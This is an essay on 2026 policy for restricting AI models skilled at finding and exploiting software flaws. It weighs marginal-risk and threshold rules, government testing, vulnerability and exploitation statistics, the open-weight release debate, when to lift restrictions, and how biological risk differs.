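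Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up, used a similar argument against the American export controls of June. He helped organise an open letter whose signatories said that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Yet even this prominent opponent of the controls called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs, and said it was especially good at writing working exploits, when Hendrix (2026) interviewed him in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

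Measuring only marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. If each new model lets attackers succeed 5% more often than the one before, each release seems to add little risk, but after ten releases attackers succeed 63% more often than at the start.

### Capability thresholds

A developer can instead decide in advance that any model with certain abilities will get stronger safeguards, whatever other models can do. For example, OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions because it judged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold.

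A fixed threshold prevents the gradual drift that marginal risk allows, because the tenth model has to meet the same standard as the first. But it only helps a developer decide when to start restricting a model, not when to stop. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about four days. If GLM-5.3 had been as capable as Astra, Astra would still have crossed the threshold, but restricting it would have protected almost nobody.

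Astra seems to have been well ahead of GLM-5.3 at carrying out whole attacks. In terms of marginal risk, OpenAI therefore had a good reason to restrict that ability and a weaker reason to restrict anything GLM-5.3 could already do.

Developers also set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. A company in a hurry to sell a model might set the threshold too high, and one that wants attention might be inclined to declare its model dangerous.

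### Government tests before release

Outside testers can check developers' claims about their models' skill. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview within a week of its announcement and, according to Willison (2026), supported Anthropic's claims. By late June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let the US government review their models, and the government was pressing Meta to join, according to New York Times reporting relayed by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #4*. The reviews are officially voluntary, but thezvi doubts that a company could safely refuse, partly because the government is also a large customer.

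A good score is only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Willison cites the writer Drew Breunig, who observed that Mythos Preview did better in the UK tests the more tokens the testers paid for. A criminal group with more money or patience than the testers might get further.

These agreements also don't cover Z.ai. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about 20 days after the weights came out. That was too late to influence the release, though the findings could still warn defenders.

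A Lawfare commentary expresses doubt that holding a model back for 90 days, with the White House approving who gets it, would achieve much. It suggests that the government first find out how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether vendors are fixing them, and what researchers can find with older and open-weight models. These are sensible things to measure, and the last would provide the baseline for judging a new model's marginal risk. But if the government waits for the results before restricting access and they turn out to be bad, a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

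### What a rising count of flaws means

The most visible change in 2026 is the number of published flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities from 21 large software organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also covers all other organisations that publish such reports. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts monthly additions to CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack. 0dayNews' separate count, *CISA KEV additions by month*, gives the same figures for January to October.

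| Month of 2026 | Serious flaws published (Epoch AI) | Added to CISA's catalogue (KBY Technologies) | Added in the same month of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,035 | 17 | 14 |
| February | 1,905 | 28 | 27 |
| March | 2,926 | 26 | 32 |
| April | 2,561 | 31 | 15 |
| May | 3,247 | 21 | 24 |
| June | 4,125 | 23 | 20 |
| July | 5,422 | 26 | 20 |
| August | 7,045 | 31 | 15 |
| September | 7,749 | 43 | 16 |
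| October | 8,491 | 36 | 31 |

Newly published flaws are usually old ones that somebody has just found. If the software's own maker found them and users get the fixes automatically, a higher count of published flaws means better defence. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in a July update to Chrome, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, and that its own staff had found 401 of the 433.

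If users don't install the fix, publishing the flaw may put them in more danger. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Totolink, whose software runs home routers, was one of the vendors behind much of the year's increase, and many people never update a router. Greig also describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent found early in the year. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

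When the count of published flaws rises, both defenders and attackers may be finding more. If AI makes flaws easier to find, defenders fix more of them, but attackers with similar models probably find more too, and nobody publishes those.

Some of the rise may have little to do with Mythos Preview. Poleg (2026) notes in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that the increase had begun by February, although Anthropic and its partners may have been using the model before its announcement. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* finds that disclosures were accelerating before AI.

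The count also omits many flaws. Cloud companies routinely fix flaws in their own services without publishing them, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a report warning that small, single-use programs written by AI will have many flaws that never appear in a public catalogue.

### Counting attacks

The number of flaws attackers exploit is a more relevant measure than the number published. From April to July, the number of serious flaws published each month doubled, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws hardly changed. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Business Standard in July that the numbers didn't support the "doom and gloom prophets". Cisco Talos (2026), the network-equipment maker's security research arm, found that exploited flaws had grown only 13% by the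 middle of the year.

The gap opened soon afterwards. From August to 27 November, CISA added 152 flaws, compared with 72 in the same period of 2025. GLM-5.3 can't explain the start of this rise, because its weights came out only at the end of August. The rise is more plausibly a delayed effect of the spring's disclosures. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that, among flaws that attackers exploit, the median time from disclosure to first confirmed attack is 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier.

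Google's figures suggest something similar. Its researchers counted 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Eleven of the 18 were zero-days, up from 8 in 2025, so N-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Zero-days rose by more than a third, though ITPro calls the increase marginal. Attackers still seem to have gained more from published fixes than from finding flaws themselves.

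Flaws found by AI have so far led to few known attacks. Garrity (2026) traced 1,061 published flaws from the first half of the year to AI tools and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. Joos notes that this is roughly the rate for all flaws. Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. The low number of attacks could mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that attackers would never have wanted to use most of them.

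Researchers' figures can also differ widely because they measure different things. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Business Standard that attackers now take 24 hours on average to exploit a flaw, down from 72. This average is hard to reconcile with a median of 80 days unless the two figures cover different flaws or start from different dates. Both fell by a third or more, and the downward trend is easier to trust than either number.

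Incident counts depend on someone working out that an attacker used AI. In October, attackers disrupted the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. Many people suspected that the attackers had used AI, but according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, nobody has confirmed it. The security company Claroty showed that it could build exploits for the same systems with AI in 28 minutes for about $6, but this doesn't establish that the attackers did so.

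Money lost would be the most useful measure, but victims often hide their losses or don't know them for months, and one large theft can dominate a year's total. Ransomware, a major source of losses, has shown no sign of a surge so far. CISA marked 28 of this year's additions to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities as used by ransomware gangs, compared with 29 in the same period of 2025.

### The missing comparison

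All these figures come from a world in which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. To know what the restriction achieved, we would have to compare them with figures from an open release in April, which never happened.

GLM-5.3's release is a poor substitute for a test of open release from the start. Attackers got a comparable model in August, but by then Mozilla, Google and others had repaired thousands of flaws. If little went wrong afterwards, it would be unclear whether the danger was exaggerated or the head start worked. Mosk's comparison of Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian ones comes closer, but it shows what firms gained from access that others lacked. Under open release, all firms would have had the model, and so would attackers.

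Anthropic could partly test whether restricting access helped defenders, because it knows which flaws found by Mythos Preview are still unpatched. It could check how many of these flaws attackers exploit now that they have GLM-5.3. If attackers exploited 1% of the unpatched flaws, they might have exploited about 1% of the patched ones too, so the 421 patches completed by late August would have stopped them from exploiting about four. The estimate would be rough, because maintainers tend to fix the worst flaws first and careful attackers hide what they exploit.

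### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and favours open-weight models, tried to settle the question by looking at what happened after GLM-5.3's release. Earlier in the year, in the newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had rejected calls to restrict open models but conceded that the danger to software was more tangible than earlier worries about biology.

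Others had made much more pessimistic predictions in April. Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to get zero-day exploits for almost all the world's software, and said "it would be chaos".

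On 6 October, Lambert replied that these warnings seemed to be wrong, since GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and there was little public evidence of change. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model. He expected a clear increase in incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a new kind of danger.

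| Date | What people could see by then |
|---|---|
| 6 October | GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for 39 days, and nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. CISA had added 43 flaws in September, more than in any other month since the start of 2025. |
| 30 October | The PHP flaws had forced government websites offline. A lone hacker had entered more than 100 company websites. Hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. |
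| 27 November | CISA had added 42 flaws that month, compared with 10 in the same part of November 2025. Known break-ins through the PHP flaws were still few. |

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, also noted in early October that there were no known attacks with GLM-5.3. This fits both views. Lambert could say that the model's abilities mattered less than people feared. His opponents could answer that defenders had used the head start well, that 39 days was too short for attackers to learn to use the model, or that nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's own computer.

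October's events also fit both views. The PHP flaws were serious, but defenders found them first and had a fix ready. They had also used closed models from Google and OpenAI, as Mother Jones pointed out, so the episode is weak evidence about open weights. The lone hacker used ordinary models, which could mean either that criminals don't need anything like Mythos or that they would have done far more damage with it.

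By 25 October, Lambert was asking whether he had been wrong, in a podcast episode with Florian Brand. Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. He also gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a time of instability.

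This changed his description more than his forecast, since he had expected more incidents from the start. "Fine" and "disaster" are too vague to score. In April, both sides could have named a figure and a deadline, such as exploited flaws doubling within six months of a comparable open model's release.

The evidence still counts against the strongest warnings. Thousands of reported flaws were unfixed when GLM-5.3 arrived, so the head start can't have removed most of the danger, yet three months later there had been nothing like chaos in all the world's software. But Lambert can't infer from a quiet September that April would have been quiet too, because in April many more of the worst flaws were still open and defenders had much less practice.

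Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society could wait and see how serious criminal hacking becomes, because the damage would be noticed in time to respond, unlike a takeover by a superintelligent AI that hid its intentions. That is a reasonable argument against banning open models in advance. But the response would have to be better defence, because nobody could recall the weights once they were released.

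### When to widen access

A developer has to decide how long to restrict a model before this dispute is settled. It could end a restriction on a fixed date, once users have installed enough of the fixes, or once people can download a comparable model. These rules would have given very different results for Mythos Preview.

| Rule | When Anthropic would have widened access |
|---|---|
| 90 days after the announcement | 6 July, 53 days before GLM-5.3 |
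| When maintainers have patched half of the reported flaws | Not by 2 November, when the share was 12% |
| When a comparable open-weight model arrives | About 28 August, or 29 September if Anthropic had waited to publish its own tests |

A fixed date is easy to check, and it gives defenders a deadline to plan around. But the developer has to choose it before anyone knows how quickly rivals will catch up or how long repairs will take.

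The share of fixes installed is the measure closest to the restriction's purpose. In April, thezvi's understanding in *Claude Mythos #2* was that Anthropic was holding the model back until the most important software was much more secure. But the share can fall even while defenders make progress, as it did for Anthropic's reports between August and November, when new reports arrived faster than patches. If the restriction is lifted only once the share is high enough, a model that is better at finding flaws will stay restricted longer.

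A developer could avoid this by counting only flaws reported in, for example, the first two months. It would still need to know whether users had installed the fixes. Makers of self-updating software can measure this, but most open-source projects can't. Even patches are hard to count. Of 1,611 AI-found flaws with a 90-day deadline, Garrity found only 27 patched by 21 July. Anthropic had already listed 97 in May, so the two were probably counting different things.

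Many projects may also never reach a high target. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI head Sam Altman said in the autumn that he no longer expected people to be able to patch all the bugs. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* recommends also assessing a project's health, such as whether it has maintainers from several organisations and tests its code automatically. A healthy project can deal with findings from both the current model and the next one.

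The case for widening access is strongest once a comparable open model is released, because attackers can then get most of the capabilities that the restriction withheld. But a developer that waits until then helps the defenders it left out only after the head start has ended. Testers can also misjudge whether a model is comparable, as Japan's institute nearly did when it first ran GLM-5.3 with the wrong settings.

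Combining the rules would probably be best. A developer could announce a latest date for widening access, perhaps four months away based on the recent lag, and do it sooner if users install most of the early fixes or a comparable open model appears. It could also release abilities separately. Public models were already fairly good at finding flaws in April, so more defenders could have had that ability early while exploit-building stayed restricted.

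Developers shouldn't decide alone whether to restrict access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that developers can't see the whole threat, while the US government has classified intelligence about what attackers are doing. An agency that knew a hostile state already had a comparable model could tell the developer that the restriction no longer protected anyone from that state.

### What changes in biology

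Some developers also restrict models because they fear the models could help someone make a biological weapon. The five premises also apply to that risk, but they lead to different conclusions.

It is harder to establish how much a model would help an attacker in biology than in cybersecurity. A researcher can test an exploit on a private copy of a program within minutes, but nobody can safely test whether a model's advice would produce a dangerous pathogen. The attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, which a model can't fully supply. These obstacles reduce the risk, even after someone publishes the model's weights.

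Lead time depends on rivals in much the same way, since anyone can copy an open-weight model, whatever its capabilities. But defence is much slower. The first Covid vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was a record, and a vaccine may protect against only one disease. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but nearly all of them have to take part, because a buyer can go to one that doesn't. Getting them to do so could take years of legislation and negotiation.

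In the simple exposure model, if a flaw takes six months to fix, five months of lead time cuts exposure from six months to one. If a biological defence takes five years, the same lead cuts exposure from 60 months to 55. In the biological case, a short head start therefore achieves little by itself, and restricting the AI model for much longer makes more sense.

The fourth premise is also weaker, because an attacker can choose among many pathogens and a vaccine for one may not protect against another. Cleaner indoor air and early outbreak detection would help against many diseases, much as backup power helps a hospital whichever flaw attackers exploit.

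Restriction can also hinder vaccine researchers, who may need the functions that a developer blocks. But far fewer people need those functions than need to test software, so a developer can check applicants more carefully without leaving out most defenders.

Waiting to see what happens is also much riskier with biological attacks than with hacking. Hackers cause many small losses before they cause a large one, so governments get some warning, but the first successful biological attack could be catastrophic.
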